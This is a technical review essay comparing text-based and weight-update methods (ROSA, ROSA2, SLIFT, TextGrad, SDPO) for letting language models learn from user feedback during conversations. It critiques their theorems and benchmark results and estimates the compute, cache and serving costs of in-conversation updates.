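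ROSA2 rewrites the text and updates the weights after every failure, without determining which reason applies. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, and in tests, doing both solved more problems than doing either alone. But these results are weak evidence for the explanation, because the mathematics problems are clearly worded and the simulated user only repeats a fixed message, so there is little hidden intention to recover. The rewriting probably helps because the model finds mistakes in its failed solution, since replacing the rewriting method with ordinary self-critique gave almost the same accuracy.

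Wei and colleagues also report failures in which the model did not know an unusual programming library. The fixed message in these tests could not supply the missing facts, but a real user's reply might.

### Does clearer wording shrink the weight change?

Wei and colleagues offer a theorem to support their claim that the streams help each other. Let *x* be the original wording and *x*\* a clearer one that brings the model's policy closer to the user's ideal policy. They claim that the clearer wording always needs a smaller weight change:

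‖Δθ(*x*\*)‖ < ‖Δθ(*x*)‖.

The proof uses *R*, the gap between the target policy and the current one. The weight change is at most *K* · ‖*R*‖, where *K* depends on how strongly the weights affect the policy. Wei and colleagues argue that clearer wording reduces the gap, and conclude that

‖Δθ(*x*\*)‖ ≤ *K* · ‖*R*(*x*\*)‖ < *K* · ‖*R*(*x*)‖ ≈ ‖Δθ(*x*)‖.

The last step treats an upper limit as if it were the actual value. If one bill is at most $50 and another is at most $100, the first can still be larger, for example $40 against $30. The proof also holds *K* constant, although its value can change with the wording.

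The claim that the gap shrinks is also doubtful, because ROSA calculates its target from the current policy and the reward, without access to the user's ideal policy. The model can therefore move closer to the ideal policy without moving closer to the target.

The earlier example with three answers shows that the theorem can fail. A and B are wrong, C is right, and β = 1. Suppose clearer wording changes the probabilities like this:

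| | A (wrong) | B (wrong) | C (right) | Distance to the ideal policy | Size of the update if the user rejects A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| Clearer wording | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.91 |

The clearer wording makes the right answer more likely and brings the policy closer to the ideal, so the theorem's condition holds. But it also moves some probability from B to A, and rejecting A then requires a larger update. The proof has another problem for long answers, because the answer's probability cancels out of ROSA's weight change. In the original ROSA paper, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the target does not guarantee a small change in the weights.

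Clearer wording may still make the weight update smaller in many cases. On MATH, ROSA2 made smaller weight changes than ROSA after the first turn. But the two systems wrote different answers and solved different problems along the way, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wording.

A second theorem extends ROSA's bound on the distance to the user's ideal policy by adding an error term for the rewriting. The guaranteed gain is still proportional to the probability of each rejected answer. Wei and colleagues say that rewriting increases this gain because it makes good answers more likely. However, making good answers more likely would usually make the rejected answers less likely, which reduces the guaranteed gain.

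### Sorting a reply before learning from it

ROSA2 updates the weights after every rejection, whatever the user wrote. *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, from August 2026, proposes a method called SLIFT that first decides which parts of a reply justify a lasting change. It works on logged conversations, not during them. A frozen copy of the model splits the user's reply into separate points and compares each one with the original request:

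| Label | Meaning | Example for a request to explain something briefly | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Every fully valid answer to the request must satisfy this point | A factual correction | Changes the default behaviour |
| Spec | Some valid answers satisfy it and others do not | "Use a kitchen analogy" | May lead to a conditional change |
| Null | It gives no reliable direction for improving the answer | A request for an unrelated poem | None |

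The labels depend on the request. "Use `bw`" is a Fix if the user had asked for code for an older version of Seaborn, but a Spec if they had asked only for a violin plot.

SLIFT then trains two LoRA adapters. The first, the Generalist, learns from the Fix points by self-distillation, much as in the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. The teacher sees the Fix points and the Generalist does not. For each token, training minimises

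KL(*G* ‖ *H*) + 0.5 · KL(*G* ‖ *B*),

where *G* gives the Generalist's probabilities, *H* the teacher's, and *B* those of the original model without feedback. The second term limits unrelated changes.

The other adapter, the Specialist, reads a request and the Generalist's answer. It either keeps the answer or lists a few changes, which the Generalist then makes in one revision. The Spec points help create the Specialist's training examples but are never part of its input.

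The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 on simulated feedback from MemoryBench, a benchmark for learning from past conversations. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 49.2 to 55.9 and Ministral 3's from 49.8 to 53.2. None of the nine other methods, which included memory systems and ordinary fine-tuning, scored above 49.6 with either model.

Training on 15,000 examples of real feedback raised Qwen3-8B's score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 82.6% to 86.4% and hardly changed its score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. In the same study, Kleine Buening and colleagues' method lowered the IFEval score to 79.8%, although it had raised the score in their own tests. The results are hard to compare because the two studies used different conversations and this one trained only an adapter.

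Learning when to leave an answer alone was especially important. The full system changed fewer than 20% of the Generalist's answers on every test. Removing the training examples in which the Specialist should keep the answer lowered Ministral 3's IFEval score from 69.7% to 57.6%, below the untrained model's 65.9%. Labelling points without looking at the original request also lowered scores.

Another model, Qwen3.7-Max, checked the labels, but no people did. Of the points labelled Fix in real feedback, it classified 84.4% as Fix and 8.8% as Spec. By this estimate, about one in eleven changes to the default behaviour came from an optional preference.

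Qwen3.7-Max also judged whether each reply was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. It rated 97.0% of the simulated replies fully usable, but only 50.4% of the real ones. The gap was nearly as large when the comparison was limited to similar kinds of task. Tests with simulated users, including those of ROSA and ROSA2, may therefore make learning from feedback look easier than it is.

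### How far a correction applies

Even a clear and correct reply does not always show how widely it applies. "This function is wrong" concerns one file, while "use British spelling" may apply to everything the user writes or only to work for one British client.

| Reply | Where it probably applies | A suitable place to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| "This function is wrong" | One file | The conversation text |
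| "Use `bw`" | One project, until it moves to a newer Seaborn | A project note or a deployment adapter |
| "Use British spelling" | One user, perhaps with exceptions | A user's note or adapter |
| A verified factual correction | Everyone | The shared weights |

Much real feedback should not change a model that everyone uses, because it reflects what one user wants. The study of user comments described above gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Gemini 3 Flash judged that 47.9% of the real comments should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of its decisions in a sample of 165.

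SLIFT solves only part of this problem. It can distinguish a requirement from an option, but it doesn't record which user or project a preference came from. The Specialist receives only the current request and answer, and is instructed not to assume preferences that don't appear in them. This keeps the British spelling out of other users' answers, but the person who asked for it may have to ask again.

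A reset update limits the damage from getting the scope wrong. For a persistent update, a scope that is too narrow is usually safer than one that is too broad, because the user can repeat a forgotten preference, but other people may not notice that someone else's correction has changed their answers. An application could also ask the user whether a correction applies to this document or to all of them, although Liu and colleagues note that asking users for feedback can be disruptive.

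## Which route corrects more errors

In the most direct comparisons of the routes, a program that already has the solution replaces the user. In the main tests of ROSA by Wei and colleagues, the program responds to every wrong answer with the same message, and the conversation ends at the first correct answer or after ten turns.

The main measure is solved-within-budget accuracy, the share of problems for which at least one of the ten answers was right. Correction uplift is the share of problems failed on the first turn that the model solved later.

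With every method, the program accepts a right answer at once, so the model never has to reconsider it. This prevents the common failure of changing right answers to wrong ones. When Kumar and colleagues asked an ordinary model to reconsider its answers, it spoiled more right ones than it fixed wrong ones. A user who doesn't know the solution can't apply the same stopping rule.

### Mathematics problems

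The table shows how Qwen3-0.6B did on MATH, with at most ten attempts or samples per problem.

| Method | What changes from one attempt to the next | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | The conversation grows | 26.0% |
| TextGrad, with one prompt for all problems | The conversation grows | 29.4% |
| Best of 10 | Nothing, since the answers are independent | 36.4% |
| Reflexion | The model adds notes on its mistakes | 39.2% |
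| SLOT | Weights, trained on the words of the question | 40.4% |
| TTRL | Weights, trained towards the most common answer | 45.4% |
| ROSA | Weights, trained on the rejection | 50.2% |

ROSA solved almost twice as many problems as ordinary conversation and scored 11 points higher than Reflexion, the best text method. The other text methods were unlikely to do as well. TextGrad, for example, improved a prompt on 200 training problems and then kept it fixed, so it could not adapt the prompt to a particular failure.

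Most of ROSA's advantage came late in the conversation. Wei and colleagues also ran the test for 20 turns:

| Turns allowed | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 19.4% | 25.0% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| ROSA | 25.8% | 50.2% | 57.4% | 64.8% |

A user who gave up after five attempts would see a gain of about 6 points instead of 25.

To compare with offline multi-turn training, the researchers used the larger Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned one copy on multi-turn conversations written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and trained another with a multi-turn version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The first column below follows from the other two.

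| Method | Solved on the first turn | Solved within ten turns | Correction uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 42.6% | 55.8% | 23.0% |
| Supervised training | 40.4% | 63.8% | 39.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.2% | 66.2% | 40.5% |
| ROSA | 42.6% | 65.8% | 40.4% |

Reinforcement learning beat ROSA by 0.4 points, which is too small a difference to show which is better. ROSA therefore matched training on this benchmark without a training run, although it needs a reward each time someone uses it. Neither kind of training changed the first answer much, so nearly all the improvement came from better correction. ROSA could also be used on a trained model, but the experiment did not test this.

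ROSA also improved results for larger models and on tasks other than mathematics. Qwen3-32B rose from 76.4% to 87.8% on MATH. In the main results, across five models and seven benchmarks, every version of ROSA beat ordinary conversation by 0.2 to 28.6 points. Gains on code were smaller for the stronger models. On the programming test HumanEval, Qwen3-8B rose from 78.0% to 81.7%, or six more problems out of 164.

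### Preferences, instructions and computer control

In the test of personal preferences, which has no stopping rule, Qwen3-8B talked with 100 simulated people for ten turns each, and GPT-5.6 rated each answer from 1 to 5. The average rating started at 2.93 both with and without ROSA. By the fourth turn it was 4.33 with ROSA and 3.21 without, and by the tenth it was 4.99 and 4.70. With only the conversation text to go on, the model improved nearly as much, but more slowly. ROSA also had an advantage that it lacks in the mathematics tests, where the reward of −1 repeats information already in the message. Here, the numerical rating may give the system more information than the simulated person's words do.

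With Qwen3-0.6B, ROSA raised the score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 58.3% to 70.3%, and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, from 60.4 to 75.6 out of 100. The IFEval result is more convincing because a program checks whether the answer follows the instructions, while on MT-Bench GPT-5.2 supplied both the rewards and the final scores.

Wei and colleagues then tested UI-TARS-7B, a model that operates a computer or phone through its screen. Feedback on whether it succeeded comes only after about 15 steps, and ROSA makes one update from the whole failed attempt. Wei and colleagues later added TextGrad and ROSA2. These are the success rates for one of the two versions of the model; the other version's results were similar.

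| Method | OSWorld (desktop tasks) | AndroidWorld (phone tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 13.2% | 27.6% |
| TextGrad | 13.7% | 28.3% |
| ROSA | 17.8% | 30.9% |
| ROSA2 | 23.6% | 35.3% |

This is the clearest case in either paper of a weight update doing better than a text correction. Neither paper specifies whether the original agent could retry after a failure, as the adapted agents could. But TextGrad presumably had the same extra attempts as ROSA and gained less than a point, so the attempts alone probably helped little.

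With the small model Qwen3-0.6B, ROSA did worse than ordinary conversation on GPQA-diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 12.2% to 9.1% with the adapter on the output layer and to 10.5% with the added vector. With graded rewards instead of right-or-wrong ones, accuracy was 13.2%. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition, two of the three versions did not improve that model's score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less effective when the model lacks the necessary knowledge. But it can still help on hard tasks. On BigCodeBench-Hard, which requires code that uses many libraries, ROSA raised Qwen3-8B's score from 3% to 14%, and a version that kept its updates from task to task reached up to 19%.

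### When the text can respond to each failure

The second paper tests the text route more fairly. TextGrad now rewrites the feedback after every wrong answer, with the same model as critic and the same ten turns as ROSA. The table below shows the results for Qwen3-8B on MATH. The third column uses the paper's first-turn accuracies, 15.8% for the original model and 34.0% after training.

| Method | Solved within ten turns | First-turn failures solved later | Average turns |
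|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 50.0% | 41% | 7.2 |
| SDPO during the conversation | 53.6% | 45% | 6.7 |
| ROSA | 62.2% | 55% | 6.3 |
| TextGrad | 63.4% | 57% | 6.0 |
| SDPO in training and during the conversation | 69.0% | 53% | 5.9 |
| ROSA2 | 80.8% | 77% | 4.4 |

The paper reports much higher figures for correction uplift, including 70.0% for ordinary conversation. These figures roughly match the share of solved problems that took more than one turn. They cannot be shares of the first-turn failures, because a model that later solved 70% of those failures would have solved at least 70% of all the problems, and this model solved half.

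TextGrad and ROSA are practically tied. Their scores differ by 1.2 points, and across five runs with different random seeds the standard deviations were 1.7 and 0.9 points. The paper's main table compares the two methods on seven benchmarks with five models. ROSA scored higher in 24 of these 35 comparisons, TextGrad in 10, and one was equal. ROSA's average advantage was 1.6 points. (Two small models have identical scores on one benchmark under all four methods, which looks like a copying error.)

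With the small Qwen3-0.6B, TextGrad reached 65.0% on MATH, compared with 29.4% in the first paper, where TextGrad used one fixed prompt. So the first paper's large gap between prompting and weight updates came at least partly from a weak version of prompting.

The prompt also matters more than the choice between TextGrad and ROSA. In a supplementary test, Wei and colleagues gave TextGrad the prompt format they used for Reflexion, and its accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 63.4% to 71.4%. Reflexion reached 70.8%. Both scores are well above ROSA's 62.2%, but the researchers didn't report a run of ROSA in that format. The evidence therefore doesn't support a simple claim that weight updates correct more errors than text-based methods.

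The evidence better supports using both routes together. ROSA2, which combines them, beat TextGrad and ROSA in all 35 comparisons. A version of ROSA2 with ordinary self-critique in place of TextGrad reached 81.6% on MATH. In MT-Bench's open-ended conversations, GPT-5.2 accepted an answer after an average of 2.1 turns with ROSA2, 3.5 with TextGrad, 3.8 with ROSA and 4.8 with ordinary prompting.

*In-Place Feedback* (2025) compares two ways of giving a model the same kind of correction on logic puzzles. The user either writes a message after the answer or edits the mistake in the answer itself, in which case the model continues from the edited text. When the corrections covered every wrong cell in the puzzle, the models reached high accuracy in fewer turns with edits than with messages. The fixed message in ROSA's tests comes after the answer and does not identify the mistake, so it is a weak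 example of what a user could do with text.

SDPO, the remaining method in the table, comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) and uses self-distillation, like the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. With one answer per turn, it scored only 3.6 points higher than ordinary conversation. When the researchers first trained the model with SDPO on other MATH problems, the share of first answers that were correct rose from 15.8% to 34.0%. An update that is reset after each problem cannot improve the first answer, because it starts only after the user rejects an answer, and the next problem begins with the original weights. ROSA2 eventually solved more problems, but the trained model got more of them right on the first try, so the user had fewer first answers to reject.

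### Ten chances to be lucky

A model samples its answers at random, so it will solve more problems in ten attempts than in one even if it learns nothing. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) makes this point about multi-turn tests in general, and isolates the effect of feedback by comparing revisions made with it to revisions made without it.

The effect could be large. Suppose Qwen3-8B had the same 15.8% chance on every problem and every fresh attempt. In ten attempts it would solve

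1 − (1 − 0.158)¹⁰ ≈ 82%

of the problems, slightly more than ROSA2 did. Real problems differ in difficulty, which lowers this figure, possibly by a lot. Ordinary conversation solved only 50%, but it is a poor guide to luck because the old wrong answers stay in the context and may hold the model back.

A proper control would draw up to ten answers, each in an empty conversation, and let the same program stop at the first correct one, but neither paper reports this. The first paper reports 36.4% for best-of-10, but that method probably chose its answer without the program's help, because a reward model that chose among ten answers reached 37.8%. If best-of-10 had picked the correct answer whenever there was one, the reward model could have scored higher only if its samples happened to include a correct answer more often.

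One version in the second paper generates 16 independent answers and selects the most common one. It solved 67.8% of the problems, more than ROSA, without feedback on which answers were wrong. It used more answers than ROSA, but ROSA had a program that signaled when to stop.

ROSA's results provide some evidence that luck isn't the whole explanation. For Qwen3-0.6B on MATH, the reported accuracy and correction uplift imply that the model solved 2.6% of the problems on the first turn and another 47.6% over the next nine, an average of 5.3% per turn. An unchanged model making fresh attempts should solve the most problems on the first turn and fewer on each later one, as the easy problems run out. So the model's chances must have improved, through the updates, the added text or both.

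The same calculation reveals a flaw in this comparison. Without ROSA, the small model solved 9.2% of the problems on the first turn. The first answer comes before any update, so the first-turn rate with ROSA should be about the same. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 MATH problems, the gap is even wider, with 50 problems solved on the first turn without ROSA and 3 with it. Something other than the weight update must have differed between these runs. For Qwen3-8B on MATH, the first-turn figures match exactly, so its 10-point gain is more trustworthy than the small model's 25-point gain.

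*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* includes the missing control. On a set of hard coding questions, it counts how many answers each method needed before the first success:

| Method | Average number of answers |
|---|---|
| Fresh, independent answers | 1,145 |
| Conversation with feedback | 1,141 |
| SDPO weight updates | 894 |

On average, the conversation was no better than starting afresh each time. The weight updates cut the number of answers needed by 22%, and on one question they were 13.6 times as fast as starting afresh. This is good evidence that updates can do more than give the model extra attempts. But no user will reject an answer hundreds of times, and SDPO gained very little when Wei and colleagues limited it to ten.

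### Errors or unfinished answers

The two papers by Wei and colleagues also disagree about how well the same models do without ROSA. On MATH they report:

| Model | Method | ROSA paper | ROSA2 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Ordinary conversation | 25.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | ROSA | 50.2% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary conversation | 55.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ROSA | 65.8% | 62.2% |
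| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Ordinary conversation | 5.2% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | ROSA | 7.8% | 37.8% |

ROSA's gain with the smallest model is 25 points in one paper and 47 in the other. Qwen3-8B's first-turn accuracy is 42.6% in the first paper and 15.8% in the second. Wei and colleagues attribute their lower-than-official scores to using a simple prompt without worked examples, as an ordinary user might. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because several results suggest that many answers marked wrong were incomplete or in the wrong format.

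One sign is the example of the point (0, 3), in which the checker rejected a correct answer because it was not in the required box. The model gave the correct answer, (3, π/2), on the first turn both with and without ROSA, so the test counted ROSA's later change of format as a corrected error. Without ROSA, the model reached the same answer on the second turn, although its output noted that the user seemed to think it was wrong, and it failed both times.

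The results on multiple-choice questions support the same conclusion. The original Qwen3-0.6B scored 51.0% on MMLU in the general-knowledge test by Wei and colleagues. In the ten-turn test, it solved only 18.6% of the questions in MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the same benchmark. Random guessing among four options would solve 25% of the questions on the first attempt and 94% within ten. The ten-turn score therefore greatly understates the model's knowledge. The general-knowledge test may have compared the probabilities of the four options, which would not require the model to write a complete answer.

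The DeepSeek model's score of 5.2% on MATH is also suspiciously low. The model has 8 billion parameters and was specially trained to reason, yet it solved fewer than half as many problems as Qwen2.5-0.5B, a general model one-sixteenth its size. Models trained to reason tend to write long solutions, so a limit on length would lower their scores most.

The vote among 16 answers also suggests that most of the failed answers contained no readable result. A vote would rarely reach 67.8% accuracy when only 15.8% of single answers are correct, but it could if most of the failed answers were unreadable and therefore left out of the count. This assumes that the vote used the same prompt and length limit as the other tests.

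Readers can't tell from the published scores how much of ROSA's gain comes from finishing in the right format. The gain is still useful, since a user needs a complete answer. But a developer could get some of it without changing any weights, by raising the length limit or adding a line to the prompt. TextGrad can add such a line itself, which may be one reason it did so well in the second paper. Future tests could measure this part of ROSA's gain by counting unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

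Multiple-choice questions can exaggerate ROSA's gains with larger models. With Qwen3-8B, ROSA raised accuracy on GPQA-diamond from 41.2% in ordinary conversation to 69.1%, one of its largest gains. But each rejection rules out one of only four options, and ROSA makes the rejected answer less likely, so the model can reach the right option by elimination without understanding the science any better. Open-ended problems such as those in MATH are a better test because they have too many possible answers to eliminate.

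### Comparisons on agents

*Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) also compares text and weight changes, but in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software. It gives the example of an agent booking a flight on an unfamiliar website. The agent may look for a "Search" button when the site has one labelled "Go", and may not expect that clicking "Go" opens a calendar before it shows any flights.

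A small vector added to the model's final internal state, which one version of ROSA also changes, addresses the first problem. Before each action, the system updates this vector with one gradient step to make the model better at predicting the instructions and page text it has just read. Words on the page, such as "Go", then become more likely in the model's output. The update needs no reward, and the system resets the vector to zero for the next task.

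For the second problem, the agent explores the website before it receives any task. It writes rules describing what each action does, and another model removes trivial or repeated ones. The remaining rules go into the context for every later task. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-14B on WebArena, a set of 812 website tasks, and BFCLv3, a test of calling software functions.

| Method | WebArena | BFCLv3 |
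|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.0% | 18.5% |
| Added vector | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| Written rules | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| Both | 21.0% | 21.0% |

The written rules helped more than the vector on both benchmarks. Combining them gave the best result on WebArena but did worse than the rules alone on BFCLv3. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two may interfere with each other. The differences are small, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the route, because the rules contain information from ten rounds of exploration that the vector didn't receive.

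The rules had a much larger effect on the stronger GPT-4.1 when tasks involved several websites, raising its success rate from 2% to 23%. On three of the five single sites, however, GPT-4.1 did 3 to 4 points worse with the rules. Chen and colleagues attribute such drops to a longer context that adds little the model doesn't already expect.

A weight update can help even when the system has no rule to write down. In Tau-Bench, the agent handles customer requests in conversation and has no website to explore, so the rules could not be used. The vector could still be applied, and it raised success from 21.6% to 25.2% on airline requests and from 43.3% to 44.9% on retail ones.

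The study by Mirtaheri and colleagues comes closer to holding the feedback fixed. The agent's experience on earlier tasks can go into the context, an adapter's weights, or both. Context alone beat weight updates alone by a wide margin, but adding weight updates to the context could still help. When the updates used GRPO, adding them raised the average success rate under every policy for choosing which records to put in the context. Under the policy with the largest gain, the success rate rose in all 20 combinations of benchmark and random seed.

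SDPO gave mixed results when Mirtaheri and colleagues combined it with the same policy. On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, it helped about as much as GRPO. On AppWorld, where the agent operates simulated apps, GRPO reduced the number of wrong submissions, while SDPO increased it. On SWE-bench, which asks the agent to fix bugs in real software, both methods reduced the number of unfinished attempts. The agent solved more tasks with GRPO, but with SDPO it submitted more wrong fixes and its success rate fell.

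## Computing cost and serving many users

On MATH, rewriting the prompt and updating the weights solved about the same share of problems, so a developer may choose between them based on the computing resources they need. A written correction uses a little more compute or memory on every later turn, because the model must reread it or keep it in the key–value cache. Updating the weights during a conversation requires a gradient calculation after each rejection. Offline multi-turn training requires a large amount of compute once, and each conversation's share shrinks as more people use the model.

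Suppose a training run takes 1,000 GPU-hours, or 3.6 million GPU-seconds. That is 3.6 GPU-seconds per conversation if the model handles a million conversations, and 360 if it handles 10,000. A ROSA update on Qwen3-8B takes about 28 seconds, so the training run uses as much GPU time as 127,000 updates. A developer who expects fewer rejections than that would use less GPU time on updates than on training, provided both methods correct errors equally well.

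### The time and memory of one update

Wei and colleagues measured the average time per turn and the peak GPU memory with ROSA:

| Model | Writing an answer | Updating the weights | Peak memory, writing | Peak memory, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.0 s | 7.6 s | 11.7 GB | 18.6 GB |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.9 s | 13.2 s | 16.2 GB | 23.7 GB |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.7 s | 23.3 s | 43.4 GB | 49.0 GB |
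| Qwen3-8B | 30.7 s | 28.4 s | 51.9 GB | 58.6 GB |

An update roughly doubles the time a turn takes, so for the same elapsed time, ROSA can start out behind ordinary conversation, and it overtakes it only after several turns.

Memory use rises by 5.5 to 7.4 GB for all four models, although the largest has 16 times as many parameters as the smallest. The increases are probably similar because the models have almost the same vocabulary. To calculate the gradient, the system needs a score for each of about 152,000 possible tokens at every position in the answer. For a 1,000-token answer, that is about 152 million scores, which take up 0.6 GB, and the calculation probably keeps several copies.

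For Qwen3-32B, Wei and colleagues report that memory use rose by only 0.7 GB, from 94.2 to 94.9 GB. Serving programs often reserve most of a GPU's memory in advance, which would hide much of the increase, so this result probably doesn't mean that larger models need less extra memory.

The 28 seconds for Qwen3-8B is surprisingly long. The gradient for an adapter on the output layer depends only on that layer and the final internal states, which the model computes while generating the answer. Saving those states would take about 8 MB for 1,000 tokens. The output layer has 622 million weights, so applying it to 1,000 tokens takes about 1.2 trillion operations, or about a hundredth of a second on a GPU that performs 100 trillion useful operations a second.

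Even rerunning the whole model over a 5,000-token conversation would take less than a second on the same GPU. Most of the 28 seconds therefore probably comes from the research code rather than the method. Wei and colleagues do not report a faster version, so the potential saving is only an estimate.

### Fewer turns, but longer ones

ROSA2's rewriting step takes about as long as its weight update. In *Words & Weights*, Wei and colleagues give these averages per turn on one Nvidia H20 GPU:

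| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, writing an answer | 46.4 s | 67.2 s |
| ROSA2, writing an answer | 37.6 s | 49.9 s |
| ROSA2, rewriting the text | 30.1 s | 40.6 s |
| ROSA2, updating the weights | 29.6 s | 41.8 s |
| ROSA2, reported total | 67.2 s | 90.5 s |
| Peak memory, ordinary conversation | 90.6 GB | 93.1 GB |
| Peak memory, ROSA2 | 93.6 GB | 94.6 GB |

The reported totals assume that the rewriting and the weight update run at the same time. The next answer would then have to wait for the longer of the two, but the totals include only the shorter one. The totals should be at least 67.7 and 91.7 seconds.

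That error is small, but two jobs on one GPU also compete for its capacity. The reported peak memory for both jobs together equals the peak for the weight update alone, which suggests the researchers measured the jobs separately. If the jobs ran one after the other, a turn would take 97 seconds on Qwen3-8B and 132 seconds on Qwen3-32B.

ROSA2 still reduced the average time per MATH problem from 334.5 to 297.6 seconds with Qwen3-8B, because conversations took 4.4 turns on average instead of 7.2. On three other benchmarks it saved between 4% and 16%. But the saving on MATH depends on running the two jobs in parallel. A conversation of 4.4 turns includes 3.4 updates, since the last answer needs none. With the jobs in sequence, the total would be

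4.4 · 37.6 + 3.4 · (30.1 + 29.6) ≈ 368 seconds,

which is longer than ordinary conversation. With each job on its own GPU, the user would wait about 268 seconds, but the provider would still pay for 368 seconds of GPU work.

Another comparison in the paper lists ROSA2's time as about 4.1 times the baseline. The baseline there seems to be the time for a single answer, because 16 independent answers are listed as 16 times the baseline. At 46.4 seconds per answer, ROSA2 would then take about 190 seconds, which doesn't match the 297.6 seconds reported elsewhere.

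### Updating while the user reads

In the ROSA paper, Wei and colleagues suggest running the update in the background while the user reads the answer and writes a reply, so that the user hardly notices the delay. But their algorithm can't start the update until it has the reward, which depends on the reply. In *Words & Weights*, they instead describe adapting the model only after the user rejects the answer, while the user waits for the next one.

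In ROSA's formula for the weight change, the gradient depends only on the answer and the current weights, and the reward affects only the size and sign of the step. A server could therefore calculate the gradient while the user reads the answer, then scale it when the reply arrives. The scaling takes almost no time for 156,000 parameters. With a yes-or-no reward, the server could prepare the complete update for a rejection in advance and discard it if the user accepts the answer.

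The drawback is that the server has to calculate a gradient for every answer, including those the user accepts. If users reject one answer in ten, each useful update takes ten calculations, or 284 GPU-seconds at the measured speed. A user who types "Wrong" after five seconds still waits another 23 seconds. Running the calculation while the user reads also takes up a GPU that the provider could use to answer other people.

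This shortcut doesn't work for methods that need the wording of the reply, such as the self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues or the rewriting step in ROSA2.

### Why the place of the update matters

The delay before the next answer also depends on whether the server can keep its key–value cache. For each token the model has read, the cache stores two lists of numbers per layer, a key and a value. Each layer computes its key and value from the state it receives, using its own weights.

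Both versions of ROSA act at the end of the model, after the layers that compute keys and values. The cached keys and values therefore stay valid, and the model can continue without reprocessing the conversation.

Changing an earlier layer makes part of the cache stale. If an update alters how layer 19 of a 36-layer model computes its values, the cache for layers 1 to 18 stays valid. The server has to recompute the values in layer 19 and everything in the later layers, which now receive different states, so it recomputes about half of the cache. Ordinary LoRA adapters usually change the attention weights in every layer, so the server has to process the whole conversation again.

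*Activated LoRA* (2025) reports that attention computation grows with the number of cached tokens times the number of new ones when the cache is valid, and with the square of the total number of tokens when it isn't. For a 20,000-token conversation and a 100-token reply, that means about 2 million pairs of tokens with a valid cache and 404 million without one, or about 200 times as many.

Activated LoRA applies its adapter only to new text, so the model can reuse the base model's cache for earlier text. An in-conversation update could use the same design. However, other adapters can't reuse the cache for text processed with the first adapter on, so a second update would probably require the model to reprocess all the text since the first update.

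A server could also keep using the stale cache and accept some error. *CacheReforge* (2026) tested this with 32 successive changes to the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B:

| What the server does | Share recomputed | Same most likely next token as with a fresh cache |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputes every affected layer | 50% | 100% |
| Recomputes only where the error matters most | 5.44% | 94.04% |
| Keeps the stale cache | 0% | 84.47% |

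Selective repair is much cheaper, but it still changes the most likely token in about one case in 17.

Some training systems keep stale caches on purpose. In *PipelineRL* (2025), the weights change while the model is still generating text, and keeping the old cache made the model's probabilities only slightly less accurate than recomputing the cache. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a full-scale training run that also kept old caches. These errors matter less in training than in a conversation, because many samples contribute to each update and Motif 3 applies a statistical correction for outdated samples.

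A model can even use a cache from an earlier version of itself. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) tested this on versions of DeepSeek's Flash models. After one update, the new model scored 97.92% on a retrieval test at 32,000 tokens with either its own cache or its predecessor's. After another update, the new model did better with the old cache than with its own, although accuracy fell as the text grew longer. These tests measured retrieval, but a user's correction may be meant to change how the model interprets earlier text, and an old cache would partly preserve the previous interpretation.

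Serving software can also fail to reuse a valid cache. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) explains that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, includes an adapter's ID in the label it uses to find cached results. If each update created an adapter with a new ID, vLLM would process the whole conversation again, even if the update changed only the output layer and left the cache valid. Keeping the old ID would avoid this, but if an update changed an earlier layer, the server could then use stale results without warning.

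### One set of weights, many users

To generate a token, a GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 16 GB, which takes roughly 5 milliseconds at 3,000 GB a second. One read can serve many conversations, so providers batch requests and generate one token for each request at every step.

Personal weights make this harder. If the server merges each user's changes into a full copy of the model, every user needs another 16 GB. The alternative is to keep the adapter separate. For an input *x*, a shared weight matrix *W* and a LoRA adapter *AB*, the result is

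*x*(*W* + *AB*) = *xW* + *xAB*.

The server can calculate *xW* for all users together, which is by far the larger part of the work. But it can't include different users' adapters in that shared multiplication (*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026).

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps adapters in the computer's main memory and loads only the ones the current batch needs. The table shows how many requests per second it handled with Llama-7B on one Nvidia A100 GPU, compared with two simpler designs.

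| Adapters available | S-LoRA | A merged copy for each adapter | One adapter at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

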